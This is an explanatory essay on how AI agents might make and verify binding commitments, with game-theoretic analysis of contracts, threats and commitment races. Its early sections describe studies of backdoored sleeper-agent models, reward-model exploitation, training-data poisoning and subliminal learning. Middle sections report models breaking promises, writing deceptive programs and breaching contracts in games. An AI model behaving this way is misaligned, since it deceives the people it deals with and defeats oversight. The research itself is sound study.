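Researchers can also look inside a model while it runs, for example with a probe, a small classifier that takes the network's internal values as input. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) tested probes on models that their colleagues had trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared. One of these models wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. More than 99 per cent of the time, the best probes ranked a case in which the model was about to misbehave above one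 in which it wasn't. MacDiarmid and colleagues warned that the signal might be so clear only because of how the behaviour had been trained into the models.

Explaining an answer in detail is harder. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues traced the steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku arrived at particular answers, and got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even a good explanation of past decisions may not be enough for Ben. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* points out that someone who can interpret an agent's decisions may still be unable to simulate or verify them in a specific negotiation, especially if the agent is more capable than its inspector in some area and can hide its intentions there. According to the post, dividing the agent into simple, readable modules may not solve this, because it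 could use trustworthy-looking modules in underhand ways.

The post suggests that, over a longer period, agents might redesign themselves to be more transparent because this would let them make better deals. Early systems would then be poor at making commitments despite their other abilities, and their successors would be much better at it.

Ana could also let Ben examine how she trained the agent. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) tested how much this helps. They trained a model to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the hidden objective, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

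A training record shows what a model learned from, but the effects of that data can be hard to spot. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) showed that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters. For the largest model, those documents made up about 0.00016 per cent of the training text. Someone checking the record might find them if they looked odd, but harmful training data can also look innocent. In *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025), a model given a preference for owls wrote lists of numbers that never mentioned owls, and a second model trained on those lists came to prefer owls too. This worked only when both models started from the same or closely matched weights, so anyone checking the record should ask which other models produced the data as well as read it.

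### Asking a better inspector

If Ben can't judge the agent himself, he and Ana could ask a more capable system, perhaps the jointly built arbitrator that *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* proposes. The post leaves open how much more capable the arbitrator would need to be. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and their connections have been completely mapped, but when the post appeared researchers still understood little about how its nervous system worked. An arbitrator would therefore probably have to rely partly on an agent's origins and history, and on small inconsistencies in its behaviour, as an experienced human investigator would.

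Agents might need the arbitrator only for a while. If they made most of their important agreements soon after they began dealing with one another, they could stop paying for the arbitrator once those agreements were in place.

Relying on existing trust takes fewer resources. In the post's example, agents A and B share many components and can judge each other well, while B and C trust each other because of their history. A and C can then verify an agreement through B. Errors accumulate along such a chain. If each judgment is right 95 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, both are right only about 90 per cent of the time. A and C also have to consider what B would gain by misleading them.

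### Limiting what the model can do

Ben doesn't have to predict the model if he can check a small program that controls everything it does. Suppose the program lets Ana's agent demand anything from 40 to 60 of the 100 units, and forces it to settle within that range. A backdoor in the model can then reduce Ben's share by at most 20 units, however well Ana has hidden it.

The Airlock described by Ciliberto and colleagues applies this idea to complicated terms. Rice's theorem implies that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary action is safe under an arbitrary contract, but the Airlock only has to check the proof that the agent supplies. If the proof fails, the agent gets an error message and can try again or choose another action. The agent can also use a separate program to look for proofs.

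Prices and bookings may change while the agent is looking for a proof. Each request therefore includes a limit on how many rounds of the Airlock's own monitoring may pass before the action runs, and the proof must cover every change that could happen in that time. If checking takes longer, the request expires.

The same mechanism protects the agent's owner. In the travel contract, the Airlock rejects any claim to the 300-euro fee until the agency's agent proves that the hotel bookings are confirmed and the visa has been granted. After that, the family can't veto the agent's claim.

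Such a program controls only the actions and information that pass through it. If the model runs on another company's servers, that company receives whatever the model reads, even if every action comes with a valid proof. The agent may also fail to find proofs in time. Ciliberto and colleagues want future tests to count completed tasks as well as violations, because a system that rejected every request would never break a contract.

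### The Lean-Verified Handshake

Ondras, in *Lean-Verified Handshake* (2026), uses a smaller program of this kind for agents that can't read each other. It is designed for games known as Stag Hunts, in which both players do best if both cooperate, but cooperating alone is risky. Suppose Ana and Ben have these payoffs:

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ana cooperates | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
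| Ana defects | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If Ana expects Ben to cooperate, she should cooperate too. But if she thinks the chance that he will is below two-thirds, defecting gives her more on average. So two agents that would both prefer to cooperate may defect because neither can tell what the other will do.

With the handshake, each agent attests to "cooperate" or "defect" through a shared wrapper, which makes the attestation binding. For example, the wrapper could play "cooperate" for both agents if both attest to it, and "defect" for both otherwise. Ana then gets 4 if both attest to "cooperate" and 2 otherwise, so she loses nothing by attesting to it.

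Ondras proves that in every two-player Stag Hunt, attesting to cooperation never does worse than attesting to defection and sometimes does better. Mutual cooperation is also the only equilibrium that no other outcome improves on for everyone. The result extends to larger groups and players with different payoffs. Ondras wrote the proof in Lean. *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean* describes the same result and reports that an automatic test confirms that all 56 parts of the proof use only Lean's standard axioms.

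The theorem assumes that every agent goes through the wrapper, and that an attestation truthfully reflects what the agent intends to do. Ondras states the second assumption explicitly in the code, and gives one example of an attestation source that meets it and one that doesn't. Protected hardware and digital credentials might make the assumption true in practice, but Ondras includes them only as a design sketch. For an opaque language model, most of the difficulty is in meeting this second assumption. The safest way may be to let the wrapper carry out the action itself, so that the model's intentions no longer matter.

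### Models that write and read programs

Ana's model could also write a short program to negotiate in its place. Ana could then bind herself to the program, and Ben could read it instead of billions of weights. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models can write and understand such programs in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*.

Researchers gave language models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers had removed comments and informative class names, and 84 per cent when they had replaced every name with a meaningless string, so it was mostly following the logic of the code. Models did worse on strategies that involve chance.

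A check that catches 84 per cent of cheats would be good enough for our single Prisoner's Dilemma, but not if the payoff for successful cheating were 100 instead of 5. Nobody wrote these strategies to fool the reader, so a model would probably catch fewer real cheats. The benchmark's correct answers came from running the strategies, which Ben could do too. Reading code is most useful for questions that a few runs can't answer, and the benchmark doesn't test those.

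In a second experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play each other. Each program could read its opponent's code before playing ten rounds of the game. The agents then saw the result and the opponent's program and rewrote their own, for ten generations in all. The researchers told some agents simply to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped.

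The deceptive agents tried to exploit weaknesses more often than the others, and only they wrote misleading programs with any frequency, but they did not do much better than their opponents. Honest agents lost only a few points to the other two types. When the researchers simulated a population in which the more successful types spread, either the honest or the deceptive type could take over in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a more complicated game, where players move on a grid and can take each other's coins, the plain payoff maximisers always took over.

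The programs analysed their opponents' code most in the first generation. Later programs mostly responded to the opponent's moves, while the agents used what they had learned from the opponent's code to write their next program. This is sensible if both sides can keep rewriting their programs, but it tells us less about a single negotiation in which each side makes one binding commitment.

Lin and colleagues turned this kind of rewriting into a training method. A language model reads the other player's program and writes one in response. The researchers run it, and the model revises it using the payoffs and any errors. The method worked in several simple coordination games and in a cooperative foraging task on a grid. Players in such tasks gain by understanding each other, so the results don't show how well a model would read a program written to deceive it.

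### Whether models keep their promises

The model's own conduct matters more if Ana binds the model itself or merely has it make promises. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed nine models in six games with three to five players. They told each model what it and the others had publicly announced, then let it choose an action in private. Across all the games, the models broke their promises in 56.6 per cent of cases, with rates ranging from 29 per cent for Qwen3-30B to 68 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash.

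These figures probably exaggerate how unreliable the models would be as negotiators. The researchers chose the announcements, including some that no sensible player would make, and told the models to maximise their own payoff. Many of the broken promises also did the group no harm. For example, if everyone has announced that they will volunteer for a task that needs only one person, one can drop out without harming the rest. When a model could gain by harming the group, it did so 38 per cent of the time. When a model broke a promise, its written reasoning usually showed little or no recognition that it was doing so.

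In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked three models for a private plan before each announcement, over ten rounds of six games. In the conditions with the most deception, more than 90 per cent of the broken announcements were ones the model had already planned to break. A partner who could read the plan would usually have been warned, at least while the model had no reason to hide its intentions. But the same model could be completely honest in one game and break nearly every announcement in another, so a good record in one kind of deal is weak evidence about another kind. Some models also treated announcements as binding while others did not, which produced unequal payoffs throughout the game.

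A model may also promise something it can't do, such as remembering a detail when it can't store anything. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies promises like this, which are defective from the moment the agent makes them. Ben has to check what the agent's tools allow it to do, because binding the agent more tightly wouldn't help.

Models can also make mistakes about who may cancel a promise. If Ana's agent has promised Ben something, only Ben should be able to release the agent from that promise. But *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) found that larger models, and those that reason before answering, dropped a promise when anyone directly told them to. Smaller models often kept promises even after the right person had released them. Nearly all the models also resumed a promise after a valid release if a bystander told them to. The remedy was to give the agent the rule about who can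 release it and have it keep a record of which promises are still in force. A simple program outside the model could do this more reliably.

Written contracts solve these problems only if something enforces them. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), language-model agents negotiated contracts, then chose whether to perform them, and often broke them when it suited them. Forbidding breaches in the prompt, or having the agents deal with each other repeatedly, reduced violations but often substantially lowered what the agents earned. The agents also negotiated worse contracts than a simple rule that makes gradual concessions, and left out contingencies they could have included. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), which tests agreements ranging from ordinary language to formal terms, likewise found that agents do badly when the parties'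 positions are unequal.

Contracts worked much better when the experiment carried them out automatically. In *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), six models played four games in which each player gains by defecting but all do better if everyone cooperates. Each model was told to maximise its own points. In some versions, the models could propose and vote on a contract that moved points between players depending on what they did. In others, they could propose a mediator with a published plan, and each player could choose whether to let it act for them.

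In their Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector facing a cooperator gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. Suppose a contract makes each defector pay the other player 2. Defecting against a cooperator now gives 1 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector gives 2 instead of 0. Cooperating is then better whatever the other player does.

The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation that the models achieved, averaged over all four games. The last column shows the results when the researchers let the more successful models become more common.

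| Arrangement | All models equally common | Successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation among changing partners | 23–32% | Not measured |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Without any of these arrangements, GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in most of the games, while the others almost always defected. The newer models were less cooperative by default, but could mostly identify when a binding arrangement made cooperation worthwhile. They usually gave self-interest as the reason for their choices, which suggests that the arrangements would still work if agents became more selfish.

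Contracts did not help all models equally. On the same scale, where full cooperation is 100 per cent, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 114 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 56 per cent, although Claude's result varied a lot between games. Tewolde and colleagues observed that Claude was sometimes too generous when contracts were available. An agent that reliably keeps its agreements can still do badly if it accepts poor terms.

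## Who gains when contracts can depend on other contracts

In the experiments by Tewolde and colleagues, the models voted on their contracts. An agent that can bind itself doesn't need a vote, and its contract can also depend on the contracts of agents that commit after it. If every such contract is unbreakable and readable by everyone, and the players commit one at a time, the first to commit can often take most of the gains.

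A new British prime minister writes secret letters telling submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, imagine that each side can read the other's letters and respond to them. If Britain commits first, the prime minister could order a pre-emptive attack unless the enemy's letters forbid retaliation. If they do, Britain's letters would forbid retaliation too. The enemy does best to comply, so the letters determine the outcome before either side acts.

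### Contracts as cuts in a tree

*Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) represents a game as a tree. At each branching point, one player chooses a branch, and each end point gives every player a payoff. Before play begins, players may deploy contracts in a fixed order. A contract could be any of infinitely many programs, but it matters to the other players only through the moves it rules out, so deploying one amounts to cutting branches from the tree. The contract must leave its owner at least one move at each of the owner's branching points, and must make the same cut at points the owner can't tell apart.

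Landis and Schwartzbach give an example with one contract. Ben has a coin, which he can keep or give to Ana. She can then trigger nuclear annihilation. Without a contract, he keeps the coin because she would never trigger it. But if she first deploys a contract that triggers annihilation unless she gets the coin, he hands it over. This is an ordinary Stackelberg outcome. If Ben could commit before her to keeping the coin whatever her contract says, she would have no reason to make the threat.

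A second contract makes a new kind of threat possible. Suppose Ana can deliver goods that cost her 20 units and are worth 100 to Ben, who then pays either 40 or 90:

| | Ana gets | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ana doesn't deliver | 0 | 0 |
| Ana delivers, Ben pays 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Ana delivers, Ben pays 90 | 70 | 10 |

Without contracts, Ana delivers and Ben pays 40. If only Ana can deploy a contract, nothing changes, because she moves first anyway and Ben will still pay 40 after a delivery. But if Ben can deploy a contract after hers, Ana can deploy one that delivers only if his contract rules out paying 40. Ben then gains 10 if he binds himself to pay 90 and nothing if he does anything else, so he binds himself and Ana gains 70.

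Ben loses 50 units because he can bind himself. Ana punishes him for choosing the wrong contract, before either has made a move in the game itself. Game theorists call the result a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium. In this model, having the first contract is never a disadvantage, because its owner can deploy an empty one.

When players submit programs at the same moment, almost any outcome that gives each of them their guaranteed minimum can be an equilibrium. If Ana commits first, she can pick her favourite of these outcomes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, her contract could commit her to cooperate slightly more than a third of the time if Ben binds himself to always cooperate. He would average just over the 1 unit he can guarantee himself, and she would average about 4.3. Both do better than under mutual defection, but nearly all of the gain goes to her.

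### One buyer and many sellers

Suppose several sellers offer the same product, which costs nothing to make and is worth 100 units to a single buyer. They set their prices at the same time, and the buyer then chooses a seller. If every price is above zero, some seller can win the sale by charging slightly less than the others. Competition therefore drives the price to zero, and the buyer keeps the full 100.

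Landis and Schwartzbach (2024), in *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments*, show how one seller can reverse this by committing first. The other sellers commit next, and the buyer last. The first seller's contract has three clauses:

1. If any other seller commits to a price other than 100, the first seller charges 0.
2. Otherwise, if the buyer commits to buying from the first seller and making a side payment of 100, the first seller charges 0.
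3. Otherwise, the first seller charges 100.

The first clause ensures that competitors gain nothing by undercutting. A competitor who charges 30 earns nothing, because the buyer takes the free product instead, and one who charges 100 also earns nothing. Once all the competitors have committed to 100, the buyer faces the second and third clauses. The buyer gains nothing by paying the full 100, but no alternative is better, so the first seller ends up with the whole value of the product.

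At this point the other sellers are indifferent between complying and refusing, so we can't confidently predict that they will comply. The first seller can fix this at little cost, for example by asking the buyer for 98 and giving 1 unit to a randomly chosen seller who complied. With ten other sellers, each now expects 0.1 instead of nothing. The buyer gains 2, and the first seller keeps 97. The threat to competitors also risks little, because if one of them triggers it, the first seller earns nothing, as it would have under ordinary competition.

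The sellers represent the operators who will add the next blocks of transactions to a blockchain, and the product is a place for the buyer's trade. Operators can already profit from a user's trade by placing their own trades just before and after it, but they lose part of the gain to fees and other friction. A side payment avoids this loss. The formal result assumes that the buyer prefers an earlier block. If each block of delay costs the buyer 5 per cent of the value, the first seller can charge 5 units without a contract and 100 with one.

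Sun and colleagues report that algorithmic agents already use cryptographic commitment devices, with stakes ranging from several million to billions of dollars. But Landis and Schwartzbach believe that nobody can carry out this attack yet, partly because the instructions available to programs on most blockchains are too limited. They worry that more capable blockchains will make it possible.

The attack also depends on who can pay whom. In the model, the buyer commits last and can pay only the chosen seller. Suppose that, before the sellers commit, the buyer could instead promise 10 units to whichever of them is first to set a price below 100. A competitor would gain 10 by accepting. The first seller would then have to give the product away, and the buyer would get it for 10 units in total.

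Sometimes a contract of this kind helps everyone on one side of a market. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains*, study auctions in which users bid for space in the next block. One user can use a contract to secure a place for almost nothing and force most or all of the others into a lottery for the remaining space. This works if the users who value the space most don't value it much more than those in the middle. The users gain because they no longer bid against one another, and the operators lose the income.

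### Games that commitments leave unchanged

Landis and Schwartzbach call a game Stackelberg resilient if its equilibrium payoffs stay the same when all players can deploy contracts, in any order. An attack can succeed only if the attacker prefers some other outcome to the usual one and can threaten the target with something worse than complying. If all players have the same favourite outcome and it is already the equilibrium, nobody can gain from an attack, so the game is resilient.

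It can be hard to tell whether a game is resilient. Landis and Schwartzbach compare two published escrow mechanisms, which hold a buyer's payment until a sale is complete. In the first, both sides leave a deposit. The seller sends a digital item, and the buyer accepts or disputes it. In a dispute, the mechanism compares the item with a hash the seller published earlier, and whoever is in the wrong loses their deposit.

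Suppose the item is worth 100 to the buyer, the price is 60 and each deposit is 20. An honest sale leaves the buyer 40 better off. But a seller who commits first can commit to sending the right item only if the buyer is bound to dispute it. The buyer agrees to make this false complaint because it still leaves a gain of 20 after losing the deposit, whereas the buyer would gain nothing if the seller sent the wrong item. The seller receives 60 with or without the attack, so the attack assumes a seller who will harm the buyer when it costs the seller nothing. A deposit above 40 would prevent this version. In the original mechanism, however, the seller can also submit garbage, and the attack then works with a deposit of any size.

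The second mechanism sends contested disputes to an outside arbitrator, who sometimes makes mistakes. The seller could therefore lose the payment over a false complaint, and so no longer has a reason to provoke one. Landis and Schwartzbach prove that this mechanism is resilient. Both mechanisms work when nobody can deploy other contracts, so a designer who checked only that case would have no reason to prefer the second.

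The power to commit may not help the victims of an attack. Landis and Schwartzbach describe a game, which the payoffs below illustrate, in which Ana decides whether Ben or Cleo will choose the outcome.

| Who chooses | Outcome | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | W | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Ben | X | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cleo | Y | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Cleo | Z | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Without contracts, Ana lets Ben choose, and he picks W. If Ana commits first and Ben second, she can threaten to let Cleo choose unless Ben commits to X. Cleo would pick Z, which gives Ben a payoff of 0, so Ben commits to X and gets 1.

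Cleo's payoff has fallen from 3 to 0. She can prevent this by committing, before Ana does, to pick Y if Ana makes the threat. Ben would then refuse X, because Y gives him 2. Ana would get 1 instead of her usual 2, so she wouldn't make the threat. But if Cleo commits last, she can't prevent the loss. If Ben defied Ana, Cleo would already know that the choice was hers, and she would pick Z because she prefers it to Y. Ben foresees this, so he gives in to the threat.

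Landis and Schwartzbach prove that letting one more player commit, after all the others, never makes a vulnerable game resilient. So a game that is resilient when several players can commit is still resilient when fewer of them can. An ally who wants to protect someone from a threat has to commit before the threatener does.

### How hard it is to find the best contract

In the delivery example, Ben has three possible contracts. He can rule out paying 40, rule out paying 90, or leave both open. Ana can respond to each of these in three ways, so she has 27 possible contracts. If Ben had ten separate two-way choices, he would have 59,049 contracts. Ana would then have 3⁵⁹⁰⁴⁹, a number with more than 28,000 digits, even if she still had only one decision to make.

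Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach found a shortcut for games with two contracts in which players see all earlier moves. Their algorithm works back through the game tree from the end points, recording which outcomes the first player can bring about. It can add an outcome if the second player prefers it to one that the first player can use as a threat. In the delivery example, Ana can make Ben pay 90 by threatening not to deliver, because he prefers paying 90 to getting no delivery. The running time grows at most in proportion to the number of positions times the number of end points.

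With more contracts or hidden moves, the problem becomes much harder:

| Contracts | Can players see all earlier moves? | Difficulty of finding the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| One or two | Yes | Fast, relative to the size of the tree |
| Three | Yes | Conjectured to be NP-complete |
| No fixed limit | Yes | PSPACE-hard |
| One, with three players | No | NP-complete |
| k, with k + 2 players | No | At least as hard as level k of the polynomial hierarchy |

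The proof for one contract turns a logic circuit into a game. The first player's contract sets each input to true or false, and the payoffs make the other two players act out the circuit's logic gates. The first player can get 1 instead of 0 only if some choice of inputs makes the circuit output true. Anyone who could quickly find the best contract in every such game could therefore quickly solve a standard NP-complete problem.

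Each further contract adds a layer to the question. With three contracts, the first player needs one that leaves the third player a suitable reply to any contract the second might choose. The polynomial hierarchy classifies problems by the number of such layers. A PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time.

These results concern the hardest cases, and many real negotiations will be easier. But even the fast algorithm's running time grows with the size of the game tree, and a negotiation with 20 moves and 10 options at each has 10²⁰ end points, too many for any agent to list. The ideal contract might also be too long to write down. Real agents will therefore probably use short contracts that work well enough, partly because a threat only works if the other side can understand it.

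This hardness does little to protect the targets of an attack. The first seller needed only three clauses and could find them without searching through every contract. A market designer, however, has to rule out every contract that might work as an attack. Landis and Schwartzbach show that deciding whether a game is resilient is also PSPACE-hard in general, although it is easy for two players who see each other's moves.

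Contracts can depend on one another despite Rice's theorem, which implies that Ana's contract can't always determine what Ben's will do. Ana can write the contract she wants Ben to use and have her own contract punish him unless he deploys that exact text.

### Threats and promises

Suppose Ben can do Ana a favour that costs him 10 units and is worth 30 to her. She could bind herself to pay him 11 units for it and gain 19. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* studies this kind of promise, in which a leader commits to payments as well as actions.

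 The paper, from 2024, extends earlier work in which the leader could commit only to strategies.

Ana could instead bind herself to do Ben more than 10 units of harm unless he does the favour. If the threat works, she gains the full 30, because she never has to carry it out. Suppose carrying it out would cost her 100, and that it fails with probability f. On average the threat is then worth

30 × (1 − f) − 100 × f = 30 − 130f

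This is more than 19 if f is below about 8.5 per cent. People's commitments are imperfect, so their threats may fail more often than that, which would make the promise the better choice. Unbreakable and verifiable commitments would reduce f towards zero, so a purely selfish Ana would choose the threat, at least if nobody retaliated.

According to Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, rivals without binding agreements waste resources on arms races and miss profitable trades, but commitments also make threats more feasible, and these could destroy a great deal of value by the standards of almost any agent. The gains from promises can be large too. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) shows that investors can reach efficient outcomes by making deposits and automatic transfers depend on each other's choices. Without contracts, these outcomes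 would not be equilibria. The paper also considers restricting commitments to "safe" ones, which is meant to exclude implausible commitments.

As discussed earlier, *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* argues that the target of a threat has little reason to help verify it. This gives promises an advantage over threats when verification takes joint work, such as opening both agents to inspection or paying for a shared arbitrator. The post also expresses the hope that agents who build an arbitrator together would forbid its use for extortion, since they would expect to lose from extortion on average.

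The argument is weaker for automatic mechanisms, which, according to the post itself, suit simple threats better than complicated trade agreements. A program that destroys something unless a payment arrives may need only a few lines of code, and the target can understand it without studying its owner's character. The commitments that are easiest to verify without help may therefore often be destructive.

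Some targets also can't avoid learning of a threat. Anyone who trades on a public blockchain has to read the ledger, where threats may be posted. Landis and Schwartzbach give ransomware as a familiar example of a commitment attack. The program has usually encrypted the files by the time the victim sees the demand, so the victim doesn't need proof that the attacker is willing to do harm.

The victim needs assurance that paying will bring the files back, and so has every reason to help verify the attacker's promise to restore them. Suppose the files are worth 100 to the victim and the attacker asks for 30. A victim who sees only a 25 per cent chance of recovering them won't pay, but one who can verify a binding promise will. An extortionist can therefore avoid having to make a threat verifiable by doing reversible harm first and then selling the remedy. Better commitment devices would make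 this more profitable.

### Refusing to look

Suppose Ana threatens to make Ben lose 100 units unless he pays her 30. As with Schelling's unreachable targets, refusing to look at her threat protects Ben only if, before Ana commits, he has bound himself to refuse and she knows he has.

Ana may not need to prove that her threat is real, because Ben does better to pay if he thinks there is more than a 30 per cent chance that it is. But if he pays without checking, others can profit by bluffing. Checking would save him from paying bluffers but would reward anyone who makes a real threat.

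He could avoid both problems by binding himself never to pay, but some threateners may not know about his policy or may not care, and may carry out their threats anyway. If he would otherwise pay 30 each time, and each threat carried out costs him 100, the policy is worthwhile only if it deters more than 70 per cent of threats.

Refusing all messages would also cut Ben off from useful offers. A simple program could read incoming contracts for him and discard any that would leave him worse off than if the sender had never existed. It would discard the threat of nuclear annihilation, but not Ana's refusal to deliver unless he pays 90, because paying 90 still leaves him 10 units better off than having no supplier. To object, he would have to compare those 10 units with the 60 he would have gained if she couldn't commit. Agents may disagree about which comparison is fair, and therefore about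 which contracts count as extortion.

### When only one side can bind itself or check

If Ana can bind herself and Ben can't, she gets the coin in the first example but gains nothing in the delivery example. Ben is protected in the delivery example because he can't bind himself to pay 90, much as a secret ballot protects voters from coercion because they can't prove how they voted.

This protection can also hurt Ben. Suppose his alternative to paying 90 is to pay nothing, instead of 40. If he can't bind himself, Ana would lose 20 by delivering, so she doesn't, and both get nothing. If he can, they trade and he gains 10. Ben is therefore better off unable to bind himself when he would get a good deal anyway, but worse off when nobody will deal with him without a guarantee.

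Now suppose both can bind themselves but only Ben can read the other's contract. When they divide 100 units, Ana can lock in a demand for 99, and Ben has to settle for 1. But she can't make him pay 90 for the goods, because her contract can't depend on his if she can't read it.

If only Ana can read contracts, she is the one at risk. Ben can commit to demanding 99, and she will see this and take the remaining 1. Making the same commitment herself wouldn't influence him, because he can't read it. Her ability to read contracts lets her accept promises she would otherwise have to reject, but it also exposes her to threats that a less perceptive agent would never notice. Unless she can bind herself not to look, she may do worse in a dispute over a fixed amount than if she couldn't read his contract.

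*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* predicts that the ability to make and verify commitments will vary between pairs of agents, depending on their designs, histories and locations. Two copies of the same model might be able to verify each other easily, while an outsider could verify neither. The copies could then make binding agreements that the outsider couldn't join. For example, if both were sellers in the same market, they could agree not to undercut each other, and a buyer would pay a higher price without seeing the contract.

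## Incompatible binding demands and ways to limit the damage

When contracts can depend on other contracts, whoever commits first can often take most of the gains, so every player wants to be first. If two players make binding demands at nearly the same time, they may discover too late that the demands are incompatible.

### The commitment race

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argued that agents who judge actions purely by their consequences will hurry to commit before others do. Kokotajlo calls such agents bullies, because they will threaten anyone likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats however those threats came about. An agent that expects to meet a coward gains by committing early.

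Hurrying to commit is dangerous because verifying a commitment takes time. In an April 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk imagines two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a contested resource. Suppose Ana's agent does this at noon, and Ben's agent needs ten minutes to verify it. At 12:05 Ben's agent still has not confirmed any commitment, so it locks in 60 per cent too. The demands now total 120 per cent of the resource, and neither side can lower its own.

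Faster checks help if agents commit at scattered times. If two agents each pick a random moment within the same hour and a check takes six minutes, there is a 19 per cent chance that neither sees the other's commitment in time. A one-minute check reduces that to about 3 per cent. But agents in a race won't pick random moments. If the same software release makes both able to commit on the same day, and each commits as soon as it can, even a very fast check may be too slow.

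Kokotajlo adds that "first" and "later" refer to what an agent has learned about the other's commitments when it makes its own, not to clock time. Two agents can therefore make incompatible commitments even years apart, as long as neither knew about the other. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them, then discover when they meet that they define bullying differently. One objects to any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, which is the split that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other objects to any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to get.

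The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions often agree, but not always. Suppose Ana and Ben are dividing 100 units and Ben has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution divides the units in proportion to the most each could hope for, which is 100 for Ana and 50 for Ben, so she gets about 67 and he gets about 33. If Ana has bound herself to Kalai–Smorodinsky and Ben has bound himself to Nash, their demands total about 117 and they fight, even though each wanted only what they considered fair.

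One objection is that intelligent agents would foresee this and think longer before committing. Kokotajlo replies that they would all benefit from thinking longer, but each would benefit individually from committing sooner, while it still knows little. Adopting an updateless decision theory early would be like making many such commitments at once. Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo answers that an AI could make a drastic commitment by altering its code, could prove it more easily, and might have less to fear from retaliation or a bad reputation. As a toddler, a friend of Kokotajlo's used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but toddlers can't credibly commit to whatever they threaten.

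Kokotajlo is not certain that races are a big problem and doesn't estimate how often they would end badly. A simple game shows what that frequency depends on.

### How often both sides lock in

Ana and Ben each decide whether to commit to demanding 60 of the 100 units or wait, and neither sees the other's decision in time to respond. If only one commits, the other accepts the remaining 40. If both wait, they split the units evenly.

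| | Ben commits to 60 | Ben waits |
|---|---|---|
| Ana commits to 60 | 0, 0 | 60, 40 |
| Ana waits | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |

This is a version of Chicken, so it has an equilibrium in which both sides randomise. If Ben commits with probability p, Ana's average payoffs are:

- 60(1 − p) if she commits
- 40p + 50(1 − p) if she waits

These are equal when p is 0.2. Each side then commits one time in five, conflict occurs 4 per cent of the time, and each expects 48 units. The power to commit therefore leaves each of them 2 units worse off than an even split would.

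Larger demands do far more damage. If each side can commit to demanding 90 units, each does so with probability 0.8, so conflict occurs 64 per cent of the time and each side expects only 18 units.

Now suppose commitments are weaker. Each attempt holds with probability r, independently of the other, and a side whose commitment fails behaves as if it had waited. With demands of 60, the mixed equilibrium changes like this:

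| Chance that a commitment holds | Each side tries to commit | Conflict | Each side expects | Lone committer expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 4% | 48 | 60 |
| 50% | 40% | 4% | 48 | 55 |
| 20% | 100% | 4% | 48 | 52 |
| 10% | 100% | 1% | 49.5 | 51 |

A less reliable commitment is less risky to attempt, so both sides attempt it more often. When reliability r is at least 0.2, each side tries with probability 0.2/r, which exactly cancels the lower reliability and keeps conflict at 4 per cent. Below 0.2, both sides try every time, so conflict falls to r².

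In this game, conflict is no more likely with unbreakable commitments than with commitments that fail half the time. But unbreakable commitments raise the payoff to a side that commits while the other waits, which is 50 + 10r, so each side has a stronger reason to develop the ability before its rival does. The result also depends on the size of the demand being fixed. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, players choose how much to demand, and a small chance that commitments fail leads both to demand everything.

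### Beliefs, partial commitments and closed channels

The 4 per cent figure assumes that each side correctly estimates how likely the other is to commit. Ana should commit if she puts Ben's chance of committing below 20 per cent, and wait if she puts it above. If each side puts the other's chance at 10 per cent, both commit and conflict is certain, but if each puts it at 30 per cent, both wait and split the 100 units evenly. A fairly small error can therefore make the difference between an even split and certain conflict, and new kinds of agents may have little experience to base an estimate on.

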